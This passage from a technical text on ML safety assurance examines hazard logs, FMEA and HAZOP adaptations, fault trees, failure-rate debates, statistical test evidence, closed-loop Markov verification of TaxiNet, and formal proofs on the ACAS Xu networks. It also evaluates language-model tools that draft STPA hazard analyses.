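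Their worksheet has columns for the function, failure condition, flight phase, effect, severity, reason for the severity, minimum assurance level and verification method. It has no column for likelihood. They identified six failure conditions and rated all of them catastrophic.

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| System | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
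| System | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception | Loss of correction data from all three subsystems | The flight management system may fail to find the path to the runway |
| Perception | Hazardously misleading correction data | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure: common noise or distortion that the training data lacked | Wrong correction data |
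| Network | Out of distribution: inputs change over time, for example after a sensor update | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no output |

The four upper entries are sound, and they would read the same if an ordinary program analysed the images. The two network entries would fit almost any network that processes images. They contain no condition that a pilot or a tester could recognise, and they also lack a verification method in the machine-readable version of the records.

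The requirements have the same weakness. There are four:

- The perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the centrelines of the aircraft and the runway during approach and landing.
- The network shall do the same when it receives a filtered image.
- The training data shall include augmentation, meaning altered copies of images, that exercises all known non-adversarial variations able to affect the output.
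- The flight management system shall announce a failure to determine the sideways position when the three sets of correction data disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

None of the requirements limits the error, so a network that was always 20° off would comply with the first two. They also don't require the network to compute the sideways position, although the steering depends on it. Nor do they cover the case in which all three filters reject their images, which is one of the catastrophic entries. Paul and colleagues call their list of failure conditions representative rather than complete, and they leave the quality of the training-data requirement out of scope. The requirements therefore show what form such requirements can take, and nobody should expect them to support a certification.

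### The night result

The same study includes measurements that could have made the entries specific. It uses an existing network, which its creators trained on images from a flight simulator. They also trained separate networks, each on one lighting condition. The figures are mean squared errors for sideways position and heading combined, so lower is better.

| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on this condition only |
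|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 15.7 | 21.6 |

The loss is four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions. The average over the whole test set, about 6.4, would hide how much worse the model performs at night. The loss is also a poor basis for a hazard record, because it combines position and angle errors and doesn't show how far the aircraft would stray from the centreline. A safety engineer would need the two errors separately, and the share of landings in which each exceeds a limit.

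Paul and colleagues comment on the night result in their chapter on the model, but it appears in neither the hazard tables nor the requirements. The result would not fit either of the two network entries. A robustness failure involves variations missing from the training data, yet 45,118 of the 179,327 training images show night, more than any other condition. For the same reason, night is not out of distribution, so a filter that rejects images unlike the training data would let night images through. The error remains even though the requirement to exercise all known variations is arguably already met for darkness.

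The comparison between subsystems also offers limited protection. Darkness affects all three cameras at once, and if the three networks err in the same direction, their results agree and the flight management system announces nothing. Even when the results disagree, the system takes 10 cycles to announce it. Paul and colleagues don't specify the length of a cycle, but if the system processes one image per second, as in the simulator recordings, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would cover about 300 m before the announcement.

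Paul and colleagues do have a definition that captures the night result. They count as a failure condition any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a failure higher up, even a wrong answer to a normal but new image, which they otherwise regard as acceptable for a learned model. An entry based on that definition could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure condition | Misleading sideways position or heading at night, without warning |
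| Cause | Not established; a shortage of night images is unlikely |
| Effect and severity | The aircraft steers off the runway; catastrophic |
| Likelihood | Share of night landings in which the error exceeds the limit; not yet measured |
| Control | No automatic alignment at night |
| Verification | Simulated night landings on several runways, with each output scored separately |

The control excludes night from the operational design domain, and this exclusion is easy to state and check. If the manufacturer wants to allow night landings, it needs a requirement that limits the error, the number of frames and the probability, like the perception requirement for lane centring.

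### Analysing the training pipeline

Engineers usually fill hazard records using a method that prompts them to think of failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a product's parts, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. FMEA works poorly on a network's weights because nobody knows what a given weight is for.

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland therefore analyse how the network is made in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They start from process FMEA, which factories use to find weaknesses in production, and divide the making of a model into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field. Their template lists failure modes, causes and good practices for each step. The team using it rates severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies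 the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A high detection rating means the problem is hard to detect.

An illustrative hazard log row for the runway network could record that its images may lack the necessary information. Every image is shrunk to 8 × 16 grey pixels by averaging the brightest pixels in each region, and the network trained only on night images did even worse at night than the general one.

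| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Shrinking the image removes the centreline at night |
| Effect | Wrong position; the aircraft leaves the runway |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 10, 10, 2 |
| Risk priority number | 200 |
| Action | Retrain on larger images and compare the night results |

The detection rating of 2 assumes that testers report each lighting condition separately. If they look only at the overall loss, a rating of 8 would be fairer, and the risk priority number would rise to 800. That increase gives the team a reason to change how it reports tests. The occurrence rating is 10 because every image goes through the same faulty step. It doesn't measure how often aircraft land at night, so it doesn't belong in the likelihood field of a hazard log.

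Multiplying the ratings can also rank a moderate problem above a catastrophic one. For example, a moderate problem rated 4, 5 and 5 scores 100, while a catastrophic one rated 10, 2 and 2 scores only 40.

Some of the template's ready-made rows also need review. The template recommends automating feature engineering to address wrong normalisation of the data, and documenting the transformations to address inadequate feature engineering. Documentation helps someone find a mistake later but doesn't prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a proof of concept.

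### Guide words for learned components

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, combines short guide words such as "no", "less" and "part of" with attributes of the process. For example, "less" and "flow" suggest a blocked pipe. The team then asks what would cause the deviation and what it would lead to.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend HAZOP to learned components under the name HILLS. They tried it on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. The analysis has three levels: the whole system, the model's life cycle and the inside of the model. At the life-cycle level they redefine HAZOP's guide words, so "less" means a smaller amount of data and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They call deviations below the system level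 "latent hazards" because these can cause harm only through the hardware.

The table shows one of their system-level rows and an illustrative one for the runway.

| Column | Underwater robot | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Data flow from camera to classifier | Data flow from camera to network |
| Deviation | No action | Less light |
| Hazard | Erratic trajectory | Incorrect lateral steering |
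| Cause | The sensor briefly delivers no data | Landing at night |
| Mitigation | Acoustic guidance as a second source | Radio guidance as a second source |

"Less light" leads an analyst to the condition that the runway tables omit. At the life-cycle level, "less data" suggests that the network was trained on too few night images, but the image counts contradict this. Guide words help analysts raise such questions, but answering them requires measurements.

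Qi and colleagues also find that the levels depend on one another. An analyst who works only at system level can identify "misclassification" as a cause of crashes but cannot explain it. One level down, wrong labels lead to low accuracy, which leads to misclassification. They sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, to connect the levels. One of their mitigations requires the classifier's reliability for critical objects to be above "X", and a team would have to derive X from the hazard before it could test whether the classifier meets the requirement.

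### Insufficiencies in a fault tree

A fault tree runs the other way, from the hazard down to its causes. By convention, aviation's trees include random hardware failures and leave out errors in ordinary software. Pai departs from the convention and gives the network's poor performance an event of its own. Three of the contributors to a wrong or missing alert show how the treatment differs:

| Event | Kind | Treatment in the tree |
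|---|---|---|
| A hardware part fails | Random fault | Included, with a probability |
| The alerting logic has an error | Software fault | Left out; developers control it through rigour |
| The network component fails to confirm a No Entry sign | Insufficiency | Included, with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation |

The third row lets engineers compensate for a weaker network with better hardware or an extra sensor. But it can also lead to a serious mistake in trees with redundant networks, where engineers may assume that the networks' errors are independent. Suppose each of the three runway networks gives a dangerous output in 1 landing in 1,000, and the aircraft leaves the runway only if all three do so on the same landing. If the errors are independent, the probability is (10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹ per landing, which looks good enough for a catastrophic failure. But if 1 error in 100 has a cause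 that affects all three, such as darkness, the probability is at least 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times as high. The tree needs a separate event for the shared cause, which an analyst can add only after somebody has recognised that cause.

### The dispute over failure rates

Whether that third row should contain a number is disputed. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, an email to a safety engineering list, Pai (2023) reported that the aviation committee behind ED-324 was arguing about whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates, and that opinions were split just as they had been over conventional software. Pai wrote that EASA's guidance accepted both concepts for models, and thought this contradicted EASA's position that software has neither.

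One position, taken in the 2025 briefing by SAE International and EUROCAE, is that a model is software. On this view, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which record known defects that remain in the product. Only the hardware that runs the model is considered subject to random failure.

The main argument for this view is that software does not wear out. A part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour works until it breaks, whereas a program with an error gives the wrong result every time it receives an input that triggers the error. Aviation's software guidance therefore avoids failure probabilities and calls for more rigorous development where the consequences of failure are worse. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends the argument to learned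 models and concludes that hardware techniques such as FMEA are unsuitable for them. It also cites the models' non-deterministic behaviour, but this reason doesn't apply to a fixed network like the runway one, which always returns the same output for the same image.

The other side accepts that the network is deterministic and points out that its inputs are not. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of all inputs that the network gets wrong:

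P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x in service, and 1(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 otherwise. The randomness comes entirely from P(x). *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) adds the practical reason that a learned model almost always makes some errors even on its test data, so designers must assume that it will sometimes fail. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) likewise argues against treating such software as "classical" and asks whether engineers can adapt probabilistic safety assessment to it.

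Under this formula, a network's failure probability depends on how it is used, which a hardware engineer may not expect. Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous error in 1 of 10,000 daytime landings and 1 of 100 night landings. An airline with 10% of its landings at night has a failure probability of 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³ per landing. A cargo carrier using the same network with half its landings at night has a failure probability of 5.1 × 10⁻³, nearly five times as high. An entry that gives the rate without the pattern of use is therefore incomplete.

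The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The briefing that calls a model correct or incorrect also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". By that standard, a sign detector with a required recall of 0.9 could miss 1 sign in 10 and still be correct. The error rate would then be recorded in the requirement instead of the likelihood column, and an assessor could still find it there.

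The two sides would still record the night result differently. If the model is simply software, the result either breaks a requirement, in which case nobody may install the network, or becomes an open problem report that explains why the defect is tolerable. This keeps the defect visible as something to fix. If the model has a failure rate, the result becomes a probability that engineers can add to others in a fault tree. This shows how much the defect contributes to the risk, but counting a large number of safe daytime landings can make that contribution look small.

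Pai's argument that a failure probability exists is hard to fault, though it also applies to ordinary programs. The objection is stronger as a warning about how people use the rate, because those who see one in a hazard log tend to multiply it as if failures were independent. Analysts can address both points by recording the rate separately for each known condition, with the test sample and the share of use expected in that condition. If the rate in one condition is much higher than elsewhere, they can also link the entry to a problem report.

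The column also needs a clearer heading. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) includes an illustrative hazard table with a "required probability" for the learned function. This probability is a target derived from the hazard's severity, so it gives no information about the network. Under the paper's approach, the applicant must then compute the actual probability over the operational design domain and follow a development process suited to the assurance level. Paul and colleagues also derive probability targets from severity, and they list as an open question how to quantify a model's failure probability in the way engineers do for sensors. Without separate columns for the target and the measured value, a reader could mistake a target of 10⁻⁹ for a measured result.

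### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Filling in these records is slow, and engineers have begun to use language models to write the first draft. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts a Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents in which every component works as designed but the control of the system is inadequate. The analyst lists losses and hazards, maps who controls what, and checks whether each control action would be dangerous if it were missing, given wrongly, badly timed or of the wrong duration. In the runway system, one such "unsafe control action" would be the flight management system steering left when the aircraft is already left of the centreline. The analyst then writes a constraint to prevent each unsafe control action.

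Tetteh and colleagues say that, without safeguards, tools that use language models for hazard analysis cite standards that don't apply or don't exist, write constraints too vague to test, and keep no record of which prompt produced which entry. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error. A system with 5 controllers, 3 actions each and 4 types of error gets 60 slots. The language model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, which prevents gaps within the control structure. But the model also writes the control structure, and if it leaves out a controller, that controller's actions get no slots.

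The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. If a check fails, the tool blocks the PDF version until the engineer corrects the analysis or gives a reason for overriding it. The checks concern the form of an entry, so a clearly worded constraint with all its links can still be wrong about the aircraft.

The measurements give a mixed picture:

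| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean safety score on 20 adversarial test cases, without and with the tool's 21 rules for writing an analysis | 1.03 and 1.85 |
| Unsafe control actions per system, with models from five vendors | 45 to 183 |
| Agreement between models that word matching missed, compared with matching by meaning | 43 to 61 percentage points |
| Agreement between a language model as judge and the tool's text scanner (Cohen's kappa; 1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.39 |

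The explicit rules helped, but a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not. The agreement figures are a reason to be cautious about counting votes among models. An early version of the tool reported 100% disagreement only because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Tetteh and colleagues also report that an apparent jump in coverage of their principles disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed conditions.

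None of these figures is an error rate. To measure one, researchers would have to compare the drafts with an expert analysis of the same system and count the hazards the model missed or invented. Agreement between models is a weak substitute, because models trained on similar texts may well miss the same hazard.

The tool works from a written description of the system. For the runway system, a language model could easily produce entries like "robustness failure" and "out of distribution", because these terms are common in the literature. It could not report that the loss rises to 15.7 at night unless somebody included the test results in the description. An engineer reviewing a draft with 183 unsafe control actions should therefore start with the worst measured results and check that each has an entry.

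## Test results as statistical evidence

Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in all 3,000 images of a test set. An assessor can't yet compare this score with a requirement that the detector miss at most 1 sign in 1,000, because the requirement covers every sign the car will pass, not just those in the test set. A safety engineer has to add five pieces of information to the test record before the score can support the requirement.

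| Addition | For the stop signs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Encounters with stop signs on British roads in daylight | Readers apply the result to night driving |
| Sampling method | Random choice from a test fleet's recordings | Photographers may have preferred clean signs |
| Independence | One trial per encounter | Thirty frames of one sign count as thirty signs |
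| Correct labels | A second person checks them | Signs that both the labeller and the detector missed go uncounted |
| Confidence level | 95% | Nobody knows how much of the result could be luck |

### How many trials a claim needs

Let p be the highest failure rate that the requirement permits, a threshold that engineers derive from the hazard. If a network fails at exactly this rate and the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The test is convincing if this probability is no more than a small value α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

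n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 10 | 29 |
| At most 1 failure in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, Pai's limit for the No Entry sign | About 15,000 approaches |
| At most 10⁻⁸ per hour, the limit for the lane-centring car | About 3 × 10⁸ hours |

The 95% means that a network at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that the network meets the requirement.

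A good network can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the second row requires, has a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials. The team has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes it easier for a bad network to pass.

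The last row is impractical for road tests because one car would have to drive for 34,000 years with unchanged software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Pai's limit is far more practical, largely because other parts of the aircraft reduce the risk and the failure has low severity, so the limit can be less strict.

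### Frames that fail together

The formula counts independent trials, but video frames are rarely independent. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If a test has N frames in groups of m, and the errors of two frames in the same group have correlation ρ, the test carries the weight of

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent frames. The correlation is 0 if a miss in one frame has no bearing on the others, and 1 if the detector always misses all frames of an encounter or none. With 100,000 frames, 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, which leaves about 3,700 frames. Without any misses, 100,000 independent frames would support a limit of 3 misses in 100,000. The correlated frames support only about 8 in 10,000.

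If the detector misses nothing, the team can't estimate the correlation ρ from that test, because there are no misses to check for clustering. It is simpler to treat each encounter as one trial. The example then has 3,333 trials, close to the corrected figure, and nobody has to guess ρ. Encounters may also be related to each other, for instance if the test car passed the same faded sign every morning.

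What should count as one trial depends on the function being tested. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The paper counts each decision of the monitor as a trial, not each camera or lidar reading, and concedes that successive decisions are only approximately independent.

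### Weighting errors by use

If a test includes extra images of rare conditions, the team has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs in service, as with the two airlines' night landings. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in service the operational profile. In the following illustrative figures, the network passed every trial.

| Condition | Share of use | Trials | Upper limit on miss rate | Share × limit |
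|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 300 | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Fog | 1% | 20 | 13.9% | 0.14% |

The sum, 0.32%, is a rough planning figure because it adds three separate 95% limits. Fog makes up only 1% of driving but contributes the most to the sum, because 20 trials leave the miss rate in fog very uncertain. Forty more foggy encounters without a miss would cut fog's contribution to 0.05%, while forty more in clear weather would barely change the sum.

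Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same idea to much smaller divisions:

1. They divide the input space into cells. Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so all inputs in it should have the same correct answer.
2. They estimate from collected data how likely an input is to fall in each cell.
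3. They draw random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the network gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the products.

The main example is a network that sorts points into two classes, where the points lie on a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average error over all cells is 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raises the error to 0.49%, because the errors lie near the border between the classes, where inputs are common.

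The network's error on ordinary test data is 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted figure. In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, the test error is 8.0% and the weighted figure is 0.83%. An assessor should ask why the figures differ, because Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile, and if so, the ordinary test error already estimates the quantity they want. They take the low cell average as a sign that the network is robust, but it may be low partly because they label empty cells by a majority vote among the network's own answers, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as free of errors.

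Their confidence limit also needs correction. They report an upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives that limit only if the value in the variance column is actually a standard deviation. If the column label is correct, the limit is about 0.88%.

Photographs have too many pixels for cells to cover every possible image. For an underwater robot, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile from these and tested a random selection of cells. They also trained a sign detector for a ground robot on deliberately disturbed images. This made it more robust, but its mean average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can cancel the gain in reliability. The weighting works equally well with larger cells, such as the ODD's categories of weather and light.

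### Counting evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the engineers knew before the test, so a car with a simple, well-verified emergency brake has to drive as far as one with no such protection. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few assessors could justify.

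Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) need only a statement such as "90% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε" and the lowest failure rate that any car could achieve. They then calculate the confidence after the test under the least favourable prior distribution that fits the statement. Evidence for the statement can come from verification of conventional safety subsystems, simulation or experience with similar projects.

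If the test has no failures, the least favourable distribution puts the good car exactly at ε and the bad car just above the claimed limit p. With prior confidence θ and required confidence c, the distance needed is approximately

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The table applies this to two claims, each at 95% confidence. In the middle column, p is the US rate of fatal events for human drivers in 2013, and ε is a hundredth of that. In the right-hand column, ε is 10⁻⁴.

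| Method | At most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile | At most 10⁻³ failures per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure formula | 275 million miles | 2,995 miles |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million miles | 830 miles |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million miles | 5,710 miles |

The saving is real, but the 69 million miles only raise the confidence from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% rests on a prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and an assessor who rejects that belief must also reject the result. Zhao and colleagues describe supporting such strong prior beliefs as an unsolved problem. Their method is more useful for the milder claim, where the prior belief is easier to defend.

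A single failure greatly increases the test mileage required. For a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ and 90% prior confidence, the formula requires 186 million miles without a fatality. With one fatality, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles. On the most pessimistic reading, a good car would almost never have had the accident, so the accident points to a bad one. The higher figure depends on their assumption that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵. Raising that floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the distance to about 2.2 billion miles, so the assessor should check the floor as carefully as the prior confidence.

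Confidence also depends on the type of failure. The monitor in the example can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor has set a floor for the total failure rate but not for each type. A single false alarm then reduces conservative confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This happens because the total floor still lets the pessimist suppose that a good monitor never raises false alarms, so this one can't be good. Separate floors for the two types allow confidence to recover. Confidence also recovers if the log records only "failure", but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* warns that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic. Teams should therefore log false alarms and missed dangers separately from the start.

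Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add doubt about independence and get a surprising result: a long enough run without failures can lower confidence. A simplified version of their calculation shows how. Before testing, an assessor considers three possibilities for a system that must fail at most once in 10,000 demands:

- It is good, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ (75%).
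- It is bad, with a rate just above 10⁻⁴ and independent failures (20%).
- It is equally bad, but the tests are so alike that they all pass or all fail together (5%).

| Tests, all passed | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |

Even the good system should fail about three times in 300,000 tests, so a perfect record begins to look suspicious. The tests may be too easy, or the procedure that checks the answers may miss failures. The decline is partly due to the method's pessimistic assumptions, since the good system's failure rate could be lower than 10⁻⁵. Still, a team with a perfect record would do better to examine its tests than to run more of the same. Salako and Zhao find no such decline for a simple system that may have no faults, but they don't expect software that relies on machine learning to be fault-free.

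### Labels, reused tests, simulation and coverage

A wrong label can make a correct answer look like an error, which wastes some of the team's time, but a label that makes an error look correct is more dangerous. If a pedestrian is hard to see, the labeller and the detector may both miss them, and the test counts no error. Checking only the disagreements between label and network can't reveal such cases, so someone must also recheck a random sample of the agreements. By the zero-failure formula, if 300 rechecked agreements are all correct, up to 1% of the rest could still be wrong. A claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 rechecks, all correct.

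Even a careful labeller may not know whether the monitor acted correctly. If it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, so the label's accuracy depends on the simulation's accuracy.

Repeated use weakens a test set because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A network that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials. If a team tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team can use the Bonferroni correction here too, dividing α by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, α becomes 0.0025 and the test needs 5,989 trials, only twice as many. This works if the developers learn only whether each network passed. Once they have looked at the failed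 images and trained on similar ones, they need new verification data (test data kept apart from development).

Simulated trials are cheap and can include dangerous scenes, but their results support claims only about simulated conditions. Suppose 1% of real signs are faded in a way the simulator can't render. Even after three million simulated passes, the network might miss every such sign, so the upper limit on its miss rate on real roads can't be below 1%. Engineers can replay real encounters in the simulator and compare the network's errors in both. Where the errors match, simulated results may count as prior evidence for a smaller road test. Simulation also helps engineers find failures, which they can confirm by reproducing them on the road.

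Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a chosen threshold. It is meant to measure a test's adequacy from inside the network. It needs no labels and can point testers to unusual inputs, but it has the same weakness as structural coverage. If ten images activated every neuron and the network got them all right, coverage would be 100%, but by the zero-failure formula the error rate could still be as high as 26%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing based mainly on accuracy, input diversity or neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Testers can use coverage to look for new test images, but it shouldn't replace a failure rate in the safety case.

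### From an error table to the whole system

A failure rate for the network alone doesn't show how often the vehicle gets into danger, because some errors cancel out and others build up. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates how often danger arises in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from each camera image, and a controller then steers. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and must not turn more than 35° away from it.

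They sort positions into five classes and headings into three, and count the network's answers on 11,108 images. For the heading, the counts are:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

These percentages and those for position replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model randomly draws an estimate from the row for the true state, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft.

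The first two steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of turning right by mistake and a 12% chance of turning left by mistake. After a mistaken right turn, the chance that the next estimate makes it turn right again, past 35°, is 3.7%. A mistaken left turn adds almost nothing to the probability of turning too far, because the network recognises left headings well. That probability is therefore about 1% within two steps. PRISM, a program for analysing such models, does the calculation for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

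Engineers can also use the model to evaluate a safeguard. Păsăreanu and colleagues add a check on the network's internal values that rejects 18% of the images and requests a new one each time. On the remaining images, heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, and the two-step probability falls to about 0.4%. The aircraft stops after ten rejections in a row, which has a probability of 3 in 100 million per step if the images are independent. Ten images of the same taxiway in the same light are not independent, so the real figure is probably much higher.

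In the table, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading led to the estimate "right", but by the zero-failure formula the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the system's failure probability, but only for four steps and without the transitions they never observed. A trial with three steps suggested that this omission makes little difference. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a model based on a similar error table may not be conservative, in which case the analysis can pass an unsafe system.

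The choice of images has a much larger effect. Watson, Alur and colleagues divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). Heading accuracy was 91% in the bright images and 54% in the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would deviate excessively over 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it started centred and straight.

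| Light | Probability of excessive deviation |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table treats the light as if it changed at random from step to step, so it describes neither a bright day nor a dark one. But an aircraft in the dark stays in the dark and keeps making the same kinds of error. Separate tables solve this problem for lighting, but glare or a wet surface could also link successive errors.

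An error table from one airport may also be wrong at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each percentage with a confidence interval, so that 67.5% might become 66.4% to 68.6%, and calculates the worst-case chance of a safe run across all the intervals. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the true error rates there lie within the intervals. The result might be 90% confidence that they do and, if they do, at least a 99% chance of a safe run. Wider intervals raise the first figure and lower the second. Peper and colleagues have tried the method on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car that climbs a hill, both much simpler than an airport.

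## Proof and exhaustive checking as evidence

However large a test is, it leaves open what a network does with inputs outside the sample. A proof can settle this for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tried. The property to prove has the form:

for every input x in the region R, the output f(x) satisfies the condition C

Engineers can attempt such a proof only if they can express both R and C in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. This is easy when the inputs are the distance and direction of another aircraft, but much harder when the input is a photograph, for the same reason that a pedestrian is hard to specify.

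### A property of the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, using less than 3 MB in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction θ and relative heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

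Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, formulated ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, this becomes:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

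Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which it applies, which no test could do. But the region makes up only about 1 part in 40 million of the input space by volume, and the aircraft in it are less than a second from collision. It also leaves out half of the near-head-on headings. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder with ψ = −3.12 is flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the property doesn't cover it. The condition rules out only one of the five answers, so a network that advised a turn in the wrong direction would still satisfy it. Like the rules for recognising a pedestrian by head and limbs, the ten properties are a partial specification.

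Two of the properties were false for at least one network. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other failure was a real disagreement with the lookup table, to be fixed by retraining. A disproof doesn't show whether the network or the property is wrong, so a safety engineer should record the reason for changing either.

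*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the reverse procedure, which extracts properties from a trained network. For one ACAS Xu network, the procedure produced new rules linking inputs to outputs, and domain experts then validated these rules. Reviewers can read such rules in place of the missing design, but the rules describe what the network does, so an expert still has to decide whether the network should behave that way.

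### How a solver reaches an answer

A solver looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the condition. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

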